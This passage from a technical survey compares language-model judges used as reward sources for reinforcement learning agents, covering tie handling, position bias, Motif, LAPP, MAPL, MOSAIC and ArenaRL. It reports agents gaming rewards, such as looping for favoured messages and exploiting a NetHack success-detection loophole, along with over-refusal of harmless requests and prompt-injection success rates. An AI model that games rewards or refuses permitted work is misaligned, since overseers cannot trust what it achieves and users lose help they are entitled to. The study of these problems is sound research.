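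The formula for random errors shows how the harm can arise. If a share $d$ of pairs gets half-and-half labels regardless of merit, the average label becomes $\tfrac{d}{2} + (1-d)\,p$, the same as with a flip rate of $d/2$. Recording 37% of pairs as ties would shrink a reward gap of 1.39 to 0.80. Discarding those pairs leaves the gap unchanged, provided the remaining pairs are similar.

Ties did no harm in *B-Pref*, but there the teacher called them only when the true rewards were close. A judge that contradicts itself has not established that two behaviours are equal. A reasonable rule is to record a tie when the judge says in both orders that the behaviours are equally good, and to discard the pair when its answers conflict or it says it cannot tell. RL-SaLLM-F cannot apply this rule, because its prompt uses the answer 0 for both cases, so it discards all such pairs. (With GPT-4o as the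 judge, such answers were more common.)

### What asking in both orders can catch

Judging each pair in both orders removes errors that depend on the order of presentation, and some judges make many of these. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured them on written summaries rather than agent behaviour. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second both times in 273 of its 329 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases, split more evenly between first and second.

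The effect of position bias depends on how the program orders each pair. If the newer segment always comes second, a judge that favours the second position introduces a systematic error that rewards newer behaviour. If the program shuffles the order, the bias acts like random error. A judge that ignores the content on a share $b$ of pairs then gets half of those pairs wrong on average, which is equivalent to a flip rate of $b/2$. Shuffling requires no extra queries, but querying the judge again with the order reversed also identifies which pairs the bias affected.

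The double check cannot catch a mistake that the judge makes in both orders. The Button Press figures give a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. Without the check, the judge was right 63.1% of the time. If its errors in the two orders were independent, both answers would be right on about 40% of pairs and both wrong on about 14%. The check would discard the remaining pairs, about 47%, because the answers conflict, and about 74% of the surviving labels would be right. In fact it discarded 36.7% of pairs, and 72.3% of the surviving labels were right. Wrong labels that passed the check therefore made up about 17.5% of all pairs, compared with the 14% expected if errors were independent.

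This comparison is loose, because the 63.1% comes from separate training runs in which a different policy produced different pairs. But the assumption of independent errors at a uniform rate would fail with any other value too. For the program to discard only 36.7% of pairs under that assumption, the judge would have to be right 76% of the time on a single query, and 91% of the surviving labels would then be right. Ties make the mismatch worse, because the program discards every pair on which the judge answers 0, which raises the discard rate.

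Still, random guessing could explain the figures without any systematic errors. A judge that is always right on 27% of pairs and guesses on the rest would be right 63% of the time on a single query. The check would discard 37% of its pairs, and 71% of the surviving labels would be right. These values are close to all three observed numbers. A judge that consistently misread certain coordinates could produce similar ones. Querying the surviving pairs several more times would help separate the two explanations, because guesses would vary between queries while misreadings would repeat.

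Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* had two Gemini models rank descriptions of lunar landings presented in two different orders. The stronger model's rankings were more consistent (0.87 against 0.74), but its accuracy was only 1.4 points higher.

### A judge that passed its test and failed in training

The same work includes a case where the test pairs differ from the pairs that come up in training. The task, LunarLeft, is the usual lunar landing with the added requirement that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. The hand-written reward ignores this requirement. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, received the goal and the requirement in plain language. Every 20 steps it ranked text descriptions of how the rest of each run went, and the policy learned from those rankings.

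Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of pairs with one left and one right landing. In all five training runs that followed, the lander crashed in every episode.

The test had covered the distinction the researcher cared about, but an untrained lander almost never lands, so nearly all the early pairs compared two crashes. The descriptions left out the craft's velocity and whether its legs were touching the ground. The judge therefore could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact and had little basis for steering the policy towards landing.

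A second version of the descriptions added those details. Accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes but stayed close to chance, at 53%, on nearly equal ones. The results below are from five new runs and ten runs for each of two comparisons. In one comparison, a program labelled the pairs using the true objective.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, among runs without a crash |
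|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Comparisons from the true objective | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, second descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The policies learned the behaviour that the judge had assessed well in the test. All five learned to go left, a requirement that the hand-written reward could not express, but they landed far less often than policies trained on correct comparisons. The remaining 43% of episodes ended at the time limit. The judge's tolerance, noted earlier, for landers that are standing still when time runs out may explain this, but the experiment did not test that.

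A four-point gain in accuracy seems small beside the change from constant crashes to some landings. Either the added details mattered most on a few decisive pairs, or accuracy on crash pairs is a poor guide to what a policy will learn. The 27% landing rate is imprecise because results varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval of 32 points either side of the average. Whatever the exact rate, a test set for a judge should include pairs from an untrained policy, described exactly as the judge will see them during training.

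### How accurate judges of agents are now

Plan-RewardBench presents every pair in both orders and averages the results. The best judge overall, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% accuracy. GPT-5 was right on 85% of pairs about refusing unsafe requests but on only 46% of the hardest planning pairs, which involve several turns of conversation. That category has only 73 pairs, too few to distinguish 46% from the 50% expected from guessing or always choosing the same position. The fall in accuracy on long inputs is clearer. Most judges were fairly steady below 4,000 tokens, but several did worse than chance above 32,000.

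These pairs are deliberately hard. Many of the worse trajectories are near misses, and the benchmark matches length and style so that a judge cannot rely on either. The labels come from a panel of language models, though two people who independently checked a sample agreed well with each other. The newest judges tested date from 2025, so today's strongest models may do better.

The figure is similar when a judge's choices are compared with human votes on websites. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 pairs of websites built by coding agents, each with a vote from the user who had requested them, and removed the ties. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time when it read only the code, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording of another agent using each site. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably due to differences in taste.

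Judges look much better when they only have to decide whether an agent succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 trajectories of agents operating Android phones. Two to four people labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure, and pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time. The accuracy of six judging methods, each run with five language models, ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple prompt with 48 evenly spaced screenshots was among the most accurate methods.

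These percentages are not comparable with accuracy on pairs. If a judge is right about success 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its verdicts on one success and one failure would rank the pair correctly 81% of the time, reverse it 1% of the time and produce a tie the other 18%. Correct verdicts on two failures would always produce a tie, and early in training an agent mostly generates pairs of failures.

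MobileJudgeBench shows that judges' errors follow patterns, which differ between language models. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected the trajectories that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when using the same language model. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such trajectories. In 30 of them, the judges rejected a real success, often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78. In 71 of them, the judges accepted a failure, typically one where the agent had ignored a condition or done only part of the task. Only 22 trajectories appeared in both sets.

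The direction of the errors may affect training. The researchers used group-relative training on a phone agent with four sources of reward and measured each source's accuracy against the environment's human labels.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | "Success" verdicts that were right | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
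| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate reward sources produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures as successes, and the agent trained with it did slightly better. This fits the idea that rewarding a failure does more harm than missing a success, because it directly reinforces the wrong behaviour. The evidence is thin, though, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

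Finding such patterns normally takes human labels. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) proposes the cheaper method of damaging a good trajectory in a known way, so that the better of the two versions is known in advance. The nine kinds of damage include changing an argument in a tool call, inserting a call to a tool that does not exist, altering a tool's result and stopping halfway. Another pads the trajectory with repeated steps, which directly tests for a preference for effort. Because the two versions differ in only one respect, a judge that scores poorly on one kind of damage probably has a specific blind spot.

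KC's measurements so far cover only written answers, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In English, the model chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. Its net preference for one position was only 7 points, so a consistent position bias does not explain most of the reversals. The trajectory tests are ready to run but need correct starting trajectories, and KC notes that checking correctness for realistic tool-use tasks takes care.

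## Training a reward model on the judge's labels

The most direct way to use a language model's preference labels is to fit a reward model to them, as Christiano and colleagues did with human answers. The number of queries then depends on how many labels the reward model needs, not on how long the agent trains. In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues had the judge label 500,000 pairs once and used the labels to train agents on five different tasks. In their released code, a single agent trains for two billion steps, or 4,000 steps per label.

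### Motif's three phases

Motif begins with a collection of recorded NetHack play. Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing agent for a billion steps to maximize the game score, and saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. Ten runs from different random starting points gave roughly 10,000 episodes at varying levels of skill. The collection contains about ten million observations but no actions or rewards. Llama 2 then labelled random pairs of these observations, using the prompt described earlier.

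The second phase fits the reward model, a small neural network that takes only the game message as input, processes it character by character, and outputs a reward. Each pair contains two single observations, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares two rewards instead of two sums of rewards. Processing characters probably helps with unfamiliar messages. If the network has learned to reward "You kill the newt!", the message for killing a monster that wasn't in its training data will contain most of the same string.

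In the third phase, the policy trains with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy takes the map and the agent's statistics as input, as well as the messages. Its reward is a weighted sum of the frozen reward model's output and the task's own reward. Setting the task reward's weight to zero trains the policy only on the judge's preferences.

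### Correcting the learned reward

The reward model's raw output makes a poor reward, so Motif changes it in two ways. Write $r(m)$ for the output on message $m$, rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and $N(m)$ for the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode. The agent receives

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

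The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median reward, so the lower half of the reward distribution is set to zero. Klissarov and colleagues added the threshold to reduce the noise from an imperfect judge, but it also discards some useful information. The messages with the lowest rewards include ones about kicking a kitten and collapsing under a heavy load, and with the threshold they get the same zero reward as any dull message.

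Dividing by $N(m)^3$ reduces the reward for repeated messages, which the reward model scores the same every time. Suppose "The door opens." has a reward of 2. Without the division, an agent that opened and closed one door until the message had appeared 100 times would earn 200. With it, the first opening earns 2, the second 2/8 = 0.25 and the third 2/27 = 0.07, and all 100 together earn about 2.4. After the first opening, a new message with a reward of 1 would earn the agent four times as much as opening the door a second time.

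The method failed without the count term. The judge had favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible for NetHack, but the agent's actions did not let it use these objects, and the agent kept seeking them in endless loops. With the count term, a wide range of exponents and thresholds worked about equally well.

The count depends on the exact wording of a message, so it measures repetition only roughly. Killing a jackal after a newt counts as new, but killing a second newt earns an eighth of the reward for the first, although it may be just as useful.

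### Results on NetHack

Agents trained only on the learned reward outscored agents trained on the game score itself. Adding the two rewards raised the score further. The combination worked best when both had similar weights. As the weight on the game score increased, the results fell towards those of agents trained on the game score alone.

The other tasks give a single reward for reaching a place or a character. In three of them, the agent has to reach the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with random network distillation (RND), which gives an agent a bonus for unfamiliar observations. On the second-level task, Motif learned faster but RND ended with a higher success rate. On the two deeper tasks, agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, with or without RND's bonus. Motif made significant progress using only the learned reward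 and did better with the task reward added. In a wider comparison on the fourth-level task, some other exploration methods also made gains when they had the task reward.

The hardest task is to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Before Motif, no one had reported meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Combined with the task reward, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time, mainly by exploiting a loophole in how the game detects success. With the loophole closed, it still found the oracle, but less often.

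To test where these gains come from, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a value of 1 in place of its learned reward. Agents trained this way could not compete with Motif, so the gains depend on the judge's preferences between messages, not only on rewarding messages in general.

### Why the learned reward works

Klissarov and colleagues attribute Motif's success to anticipation, as in the earlier example of rewarding an agent for opening a door. Other highly ranked messages, including "With great effort you move the boulder." and "You find a hidden door.", also describe events that open up more of the dungeon. The learned reward therefore acts partly like a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Ordinary exploration bonuses, by contrast, reward the agent only when it reaches something new, and the learning algorithm then has to work out which earlier actions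 led there.

The ranked messages support this account, but some rankings are odd. For example, "It's a wall." is among the most rewarded. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer messages. They did not test how agents perform when only the anticipatory messages lose their reward, so how much those messages contribute is unknown.

The agents' behaviour suggests a second explanation. Agents trained on the game score hurried down the dungeon and met monsters too strong for them. Agents trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which gave them more time to collect points. Rewarding fights that the agent can win could produce this result without any anticipation. Agents trained on both rewards used their better combat skills to go deeper, but died sooner.

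The learned reward also made agents less likely to kill their pet. Killing it increases the score, and agents trained on the score did so 99.4% of the time. Agents trained with the learned reward did so 33.4% of the time, although this rate varied widely between training runs.

### What has to exist before training

Motif's judge can rank only events that have already been recorded. The recordings came from agents trained on the game score, which is a dense reward. Someone who uses a judge because they have no such reward would need another source of varied behaviour. The recordings also took ten billion steps of play, a billion from each of ten agents, which is five times as much as one Motif agent needs.

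The recorded play does not have to be good. Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents that supplied the recordings. In one test, Klissarov and colleagues removed every pair that included an observation from an episode scoring above 700. In another, they removed pairs from the best and worst quarters of episodes. Each cut left about 100,000 pairs, and performance fell only slightly. Performance collapsed when they lowered the cap to 400 or cut 35% from each end. Those cuts left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the collapse may be due to the lack of labels as much as the lack of variety.

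That last result is also the best evidence that a frozen reward model can remain useful after the policy has progressed beyond the play in the reward model's training data. NetHack makes this easier because its messages follow the same patterns throughout the game. Klissarov and colleagues kept the reward model frozen for simplicity and did not compare it with an updated one. Zheng and colleagues later removed the need for prior recordings by labelling the agent's own play as it trained.

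The method can also fail before the agent starts training. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) used Motif for comparison in a different environment and reports that the reward model predicted the judge's preferences on unseen pairs only 50.2% of the time. This is no better than chance, so the resulting reward carried no information. In one of the pairs, both segments showed the same observation and differed only in the action, and the judge based its verdict on the action. A reward model that sees only observations cannot learn from such a label. Testing the reward model on held-out labels takes little compute and would reveal this problem before the compute-intensive phase of training begins.

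### One reward for each skill

A single reward becomes less helpful as tasks get longer. An agent asked to explore two levels, sell an item and then survive for 300 steps needs to be rewarded for different events at different times, and a network that scores one message at a time cannot determine which part of the task the agent has reached. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a separate reward model for each of five skills. The Discoverer explores a level, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to identify cursed items.

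For each skill, a person wrote a description and Llama 3.1 70B labeled pairs according to it. Messages alone gave the judge too little context for such specific preferences, so the researchers added the dungeon level, the agent's experience level, and how the game had changed over the previous 100 steps. The pairs came from a Motif agent's play and from recordings of people playing.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the code that determines when each skill starts and stops. After training, a user describes a new task in words, and the same model writes a short program that calls the skills in a suitable order. The agent needs no further training.

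| Task | MaestroMotif, no training on the task | Motif, trained on the task | Task reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

On three tasks that required a sequence of goals, MaestroMotif succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time and Motif never did. The comparison shows that preference labels are more useful when each set covers a narrow skill, but the labels are only part of the difference, because the designers also chose the skills and described how to alternate between them during training. When the agent instead practised each skill in a separate episode, it failed to learn most of them, probably because an agent that cannot yet find stairs rarely meets a shopkeeper.

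### Using preferences as a potential

Motif's count term stops an agent from earning the same reward repeatedly, but it is an improvised solution. If a judge's preferences measure how promising a situation is, an older technique called potential-based reward shaping solves the problem more neatly. It assigns each state $s$ a potential $\phi(s)$ and pays the agent for changes in potential. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ adds

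$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the task reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the agent stands before a closed door with a potential of 2, and an open door has a potential of 5. Opening the door pays 3 and closing it again costs 3, so repeating the two actions gains nothing. The same cancellation happens over a whole run. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

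$$\left[\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If the run ends, the final potential must count as zero for the sum to be exact.) The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. The policy that was best for the task reward is therefore still best, even if the judge's labels are wrong. Bad labels can slow learning down, but they cannot change what the agent should ultimately learn.

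*Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) learned such a potential from a language model's preferences. Its method, BK-Pref, shows the judge captions of two five-step segments without naming any task, so the labels reflect general good sense about the environment. About 2,000 queries were enough, compared with Motif's 500,000 labels, but the two environments, MiniGrid and the two-dimensional survival game Crafter, were much simpler than NetHack.

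The same potential sped up learning on several tasks. In MiniGrid, agents learned faster even when they had to find keys or purple objects, which were never targets in the recorded play. The potential also helped when the agent had to visit two objects in order or pick one up. In Crafter, it was most useful for tasks that require a specific sequence of actions, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

BK-Pref also reduces the dependence on a dense reward. Zhang and colleagues collected their data with RND, without targeting a specific task, although in Crafter the collecting agent also pursued the game's own reward. Recordings of completely random play were enough for finding objects in MiniGrid and still helped with the pickaxe in Crafter, but random play rarely gets far enough in Crafter to show the judge much. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026)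 applies the same idea to preferences over images, partly because shaping makes wrong labels less harmful.

The drawback of this protection is that the extra rewards alone give the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, because they add up to the same total for every policy. BK-Pref therefore needs a correct task reward, even if the agent rarely receives it, whereas Motif can train an agent without one.

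### Walking robots and a changing reward model

A frozen reward model is harder to use for a robot learning to walk, because the useful comparisons change during training. At first the robot falls over constantly, and the only useful comparison is between standing and lying down. Later it always stands, and the useful comparisons concern its gait. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrains the reward model repeatedly, using only labels on recent behaviour. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads numerical records of the robot's speed, height, tilt and foot contacts, and is prompted to decide what matters most at the current stage of training.

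LAPP takes several precautions against bad labels. The prompt lets the judge answer "equally preferable" or "incomparable". The fitting formula assumes that 15% of labels are random, compared with the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed for human labels. LAPP also trains nine reward models at a time and averages the three that best predict held-out labels. For tasks that depend on rhythm, each reward model takes eight consecutive time steps as input, because a single instant doesn't show how fast a robot is stepping.

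LAPP adds its learned reward to one that experts had already designed. In simulation, this raised success rates on three tasks for a pair of robot hands, for example from 92% to 99% on pouring from a kettle. The prompt also changed how a four-legged robot moved. At a fixed speed, a robot trained on the expert reward alone took 2.78 steps a second, while LAPP's robot took 4.54 when prompted for quick steps and 1.67 when prompted for slow ones. Robots trained with Eureka's reward code varied less, taking 3.06 and 2.38 steps a second respectively.

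LAPP also taught a simulated four-legged robot a full backflip. Training on the expert reward alone gave an average maximum rotation of 49 degrees, and Eureka's reward gave 53. All three methods made the task easier by first teaching the robot to jump, reducing its weight during training and sometimes starting it in mid-air.

Jian and colleagues tested the value of recent labels by training a version that used the same number of labels but drew its pairs from the whole history of training. This version rotated only 40 degrees in the backflip task and could not control the rhythm of the robot's steps. On the kettle task it improved at first, then fell to a 20% success rate. On some simple terrains it did as well as the original. These results suggest that outdated comparisons can mislead a reward model when the desired behaviour changes a lot during training, though the experiment did not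 include a fully frozen model.

LAPP depends heavily on the expert reward. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that reward and found that LAPP's preferences alone did not produce a useful walking policy. They suspected that the judge has to weigh too many things at once when it gives a single verdict. In their method, GPT-5-mini compares each pair separately on velocity, stability and smoothness. They train a reward model with three outputs on these labels, and a weighted sum of the outputs gives each state a score $\sigma(s)$.

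The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the expert reward on 100 pairs. They compared each separate verdict with the matching part of that reward.

| How the judge was asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one verdict | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt, one verdict | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three verdicts | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
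| Three prompts, repeated queries | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The overall figures are not directly comparable with the others, because judging one quality is a different task from judging behaviour as a whole. The last two rows are a fairer test, and asking about each quality in its own prompt does better there. The repeated queries may account for some of the gain, but policies trained with one query per verdict were nearly as good.

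MAPL pays the robot for improvement, using $\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$ as the entire reward. This resembles potential-based shaping, which cannot train an agent alone, but it leaves out the discount factor. In a run that does not end, the discounted total is

$$-\sigma(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\sigma(s_t)$$

The sum on the right is the total the agent would receive if each score were used directly as its reward, so both rewards favour the same policy, but they can differ when a fall ends the run. Preference labels do not fix the zero point of the scores. If most scores were negative, a robot rewarded with them directly could do best by falling over early. Rewarding the differences between scores removes this risk, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. This may be one reason MAPL learned more slowly and reached lower performance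 when Chen and colleagues used the scores directly.

MAPL's robots trained with differences as the reward followed speed commands about as well as robots trained on the expert reward, and better on some terrains. They were tested in simulation on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, with the same prompts throughout. The expert reward also penalises joint torque and collisions, which the speed comparison does not measure. The researchers still chose the weights of the three qualities by hand, and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles.

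## Ranking groups of trajectories without a reward model

Motif, LAPP and MAPL train a reward model because their agents produce far more behaviour than a judge could read. Language model agents produce much less. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a training step covers four tasks with four trajectories each, and the judge reads all sixteen. Group-relative training can therefore convert the judge's ranking of a group directly into rewards, without a reward model. But each label is used for only one update, so the number of queries grows with the length of training.

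There are two main arguments for having the judge compare trajectories rather than score each one separately. To score trajectories, the judge needs a standard that holds across very different tasks, whereas to compare them it only has to choose between two attempts at the same task. Scores also tend to bunch together, and a group whose scores are all equal has no effect on training.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

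The normalised reward that GRPO gives each trajectory is called its advantage. For a trajectory with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that adding the same number $c$ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If each reward is written as $r_i = c + s_i$, the mean is $c + \bar s$, so $c$ cancels in the numerator, leaving $s_i - \bar s$. The standard deviation doesn't change either, because every reward shifts equally. If the judge gives every trajectory the same score $c$, whether perfect or zero, each $s_i$ and every advantage is zero, and the scores have no effect.

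Han and colleagues ran into this problem when judging written plans for coding problems, not agent behaviour. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave 573 of 600 plans a score of exactly 1.0. If the other 27 scores were scattered at random, 83% of groups of four would contain only perfect scores. A reward model trained to rank good plans above deliberately damaged versions worked better. The system trained with it solved 54.9% of test problems, compared with 51.5% for the system trained with the judge's scores. Both training setups also rewarded solutions that passed the tests. Scoring can evidently work if the scorer has learned from comparisons.

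Scores that almost tie cause a different problem. If four trajectories receive 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84, the standard deviation is 0.007, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01 then has as much influence as a difference of 0.5 would in a more varied group. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same group of trajectories repeatedly and found that the noise in the scores was about as large as the differences between trajectories, which means that much of what the agent learns from such a group is noise.

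### How often scores tie, and whether it matters

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured ties while training small models to answer medical and scientific questions, so its evidence is about single written answers, not agents. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and a judge checked each against a list of criteria. An answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

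They measured the tie rate, which is the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, but it isn't uniform, so training can still use it.

When the judge explained its reasoning and then marked each criterion true or false, 26–38% of pairs tied and 3–8% of groups were uniform. Small changes to the procedure could raise both rates sharply. In one setting, asking for verdicts without explanations raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69% and the share of uniform groups from 6% to 39%. In another, checking all the criteria in one call instead of separately raised the share of tied pairs from 26% to 64% and the share of uniform groups from 3% to 34%.

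Asking the judge for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced ties in all eight settings and uniform groups in seven. It also raised the average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the larger judge. The gains were modest, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589. The larger judge's ratings agreed less well with the reference labels than its true-or-false verdicts did but usually produced better models, so finer distinctions can apparently make up for some loss of accuracy.

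However, the same experiments cast doubt on how much uniform groups matter. The model from the setting with 39% uniform groups scored 0.262 and 0.323 on its two tests, while the model from the setting with explanations, where only 6% of groups were uniform, scored 0.261 and 0.321. Losing an additional third of the groups did not visibly lower the scores, although the percentages of uniform groups come from one training run and the test scores are averages over several. The study compared only ways of scoring single answers, so it supports using finer scores but doesn't show whether pairwise comparison is better still.

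### Comparing every pair

The simplest way to rank a group is to compare every trajectory with every other. MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, does this to train tool-using agents to recognise unsafe tasks. At each step, the agent writes a plan and, if it chooses, a safety check, then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or ends the run with a refusal tool.

GPT-4o compares two complete trajectories at a time, including the agent's reasoning. According to its prompt, the agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately, not refuse harmless ones, and lean towards helping in ambiguous cases. GPT-4o writes an analysis and then chooses the first trajectory, the second, or "both are same".

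For $n$ trajectories there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a group of four takes six calls. Let $P_{ij}$ be 1 if trajectory $i$ beats $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge's part of the reward is

$$w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} P_{ij}$$

Trajectories with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as in the earlier example. MOSAIC also gives up to 2 points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for long turns, so its advantages differ somewhat from these.

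In one group from training, a user asked for a summary of research on sound-wave therapy. In one trajectory, the agent opened a research file available in the environment and scored 2.5. In another, it refused the request and scored 2. In the remaining two, it answered from general knowledge without using tools and scored 1 and 0.5. From these scores alone, the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The refusal's positive advantage trained the agent to refuse more often, even though the request was harmless and the judge's instructions favoured helping.

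Comparisons can also stop distinguishing between trajectories. Over the first 50 training steps, the share of pairs that the judge rated as ties rose from about half to about three quarters, as the agent's attempts at each task became more alike. If all six comparisons tie, every trajectory gets 1.5 and only differences in formatting and length can separate them. Normalisation then magnifies those differences, just as it magnifies small differences between scores.

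Training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a set of malicious tasks from 0.18 to an average of 0.10 over six runs. Phi-4 refused 19% of harmless tasks after training, down from 43%, but it also became easier to manipulate. Malicious instructions inserted into the user's request succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%.

To test whether comparing trajectories helps, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that instead labelled each trajectory "appropriate" or "inappropriate" under the same rules. The resulting agent followed malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs 44% of the time, compared with 25–43% across the six repeated MOSAIC runs, and scored 0.54 on harmless tasks, compared with 0.56–0.62. Its results for harm, refusal of harmful tasks and resistance to instructions in the user's request were within MOSAIC's range. This is weak evidence for comparing trajectories, because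 the researchers trained only one agent with the labelling judge and a two-way label is the coarsest score possible.

### A seeded knockout tournament

The number of pairs grows from 6 for four trajectories to 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. ArenaRL uses a knockout tournament to avoid comparing most pairs. It trains agents for open-ended work that has no answer key, such as planning a trip with map, flight and train searches. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scores both trajectories in a pair on their reasoning, tool use and final answer. It then scores them again in the opposite order, and ArenaRL adds the two sets of scores.

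The tournament has two phases:

1. **Seeding.** The agent produces one trajectory by always choosing its most likely next token (greedy decoding) and the rest by random sampling. The judge compares the greedy trajectory with each of the others, which takes $n-1$ comparisons. The resulting scores give a provisional ranking.
2. **Elimination.** The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on. Winners advance until one remains, which takes another $n-1$ comparisons.

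Trajectories that survive longer rank higher, and accumulated scores separate those that go out in the same round. With the best trajectory at rank 0, the reward is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{n-1}$$

For four trajectories, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They are evenly spaced, like MOSAIC's 3, 2, 1 and 0, so normalisation gives the same advantages.

Seeding matters because an unlucky draw can give a good trajectory a negative advantage. In a group of eight, the second-best trajectory should have an advantage of 1.09. If it meets the best one in the first round, it can finish no higher than fifth, so its advantage is at most −0.22 and training discourages it.

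Zhang and colleagues compared five formats for ranking trajectories in groups of eight. They measured how often two judge models preferred the trained agent's travel plan to a reference plan, excluding ties. Before reinforcement learning, the agent won 16.4% of the time.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 trajectories | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy trajectory against each of the others | 7 | 27.8% |
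| Swiss system (opponents have equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within half a point of comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. It did better than all pairs on two of the five types of travel task. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Larger groups helped more than the choice between these two formats. With the seeded knockout, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for eight and 41.8% for sixteen.

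The headline comparison with scoring is less informative. ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while GRPO with individual scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. But the scoring judge received only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls, which may explain some of the gap.

A strict ranking also separates trajectories that are equally good. If four trajectories are equally good, MOSAIC's judge can declare all six pairs tied, which leaves the policy unchanged. A knockout picks a winner from any difference in scores, however small, and spaces the rewards as widely as it would for a clear ranking. The advantages of 1.34 and −1.34 then reflect chance or the judge's biases. Judging in both orders removes position bias but not other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

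Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, keep this tournament but use more of what the judge writes. After each match, the judge also names the steps that contributed most to the win. Steps named in later rounds count for more, because the trajectory was facing stronger opponents. If $A_i$ is the trajectory's advantage and $g_i^k$ is the credit for step $k$, scaled so that the most credited step gets 1, the step's advantage becomes

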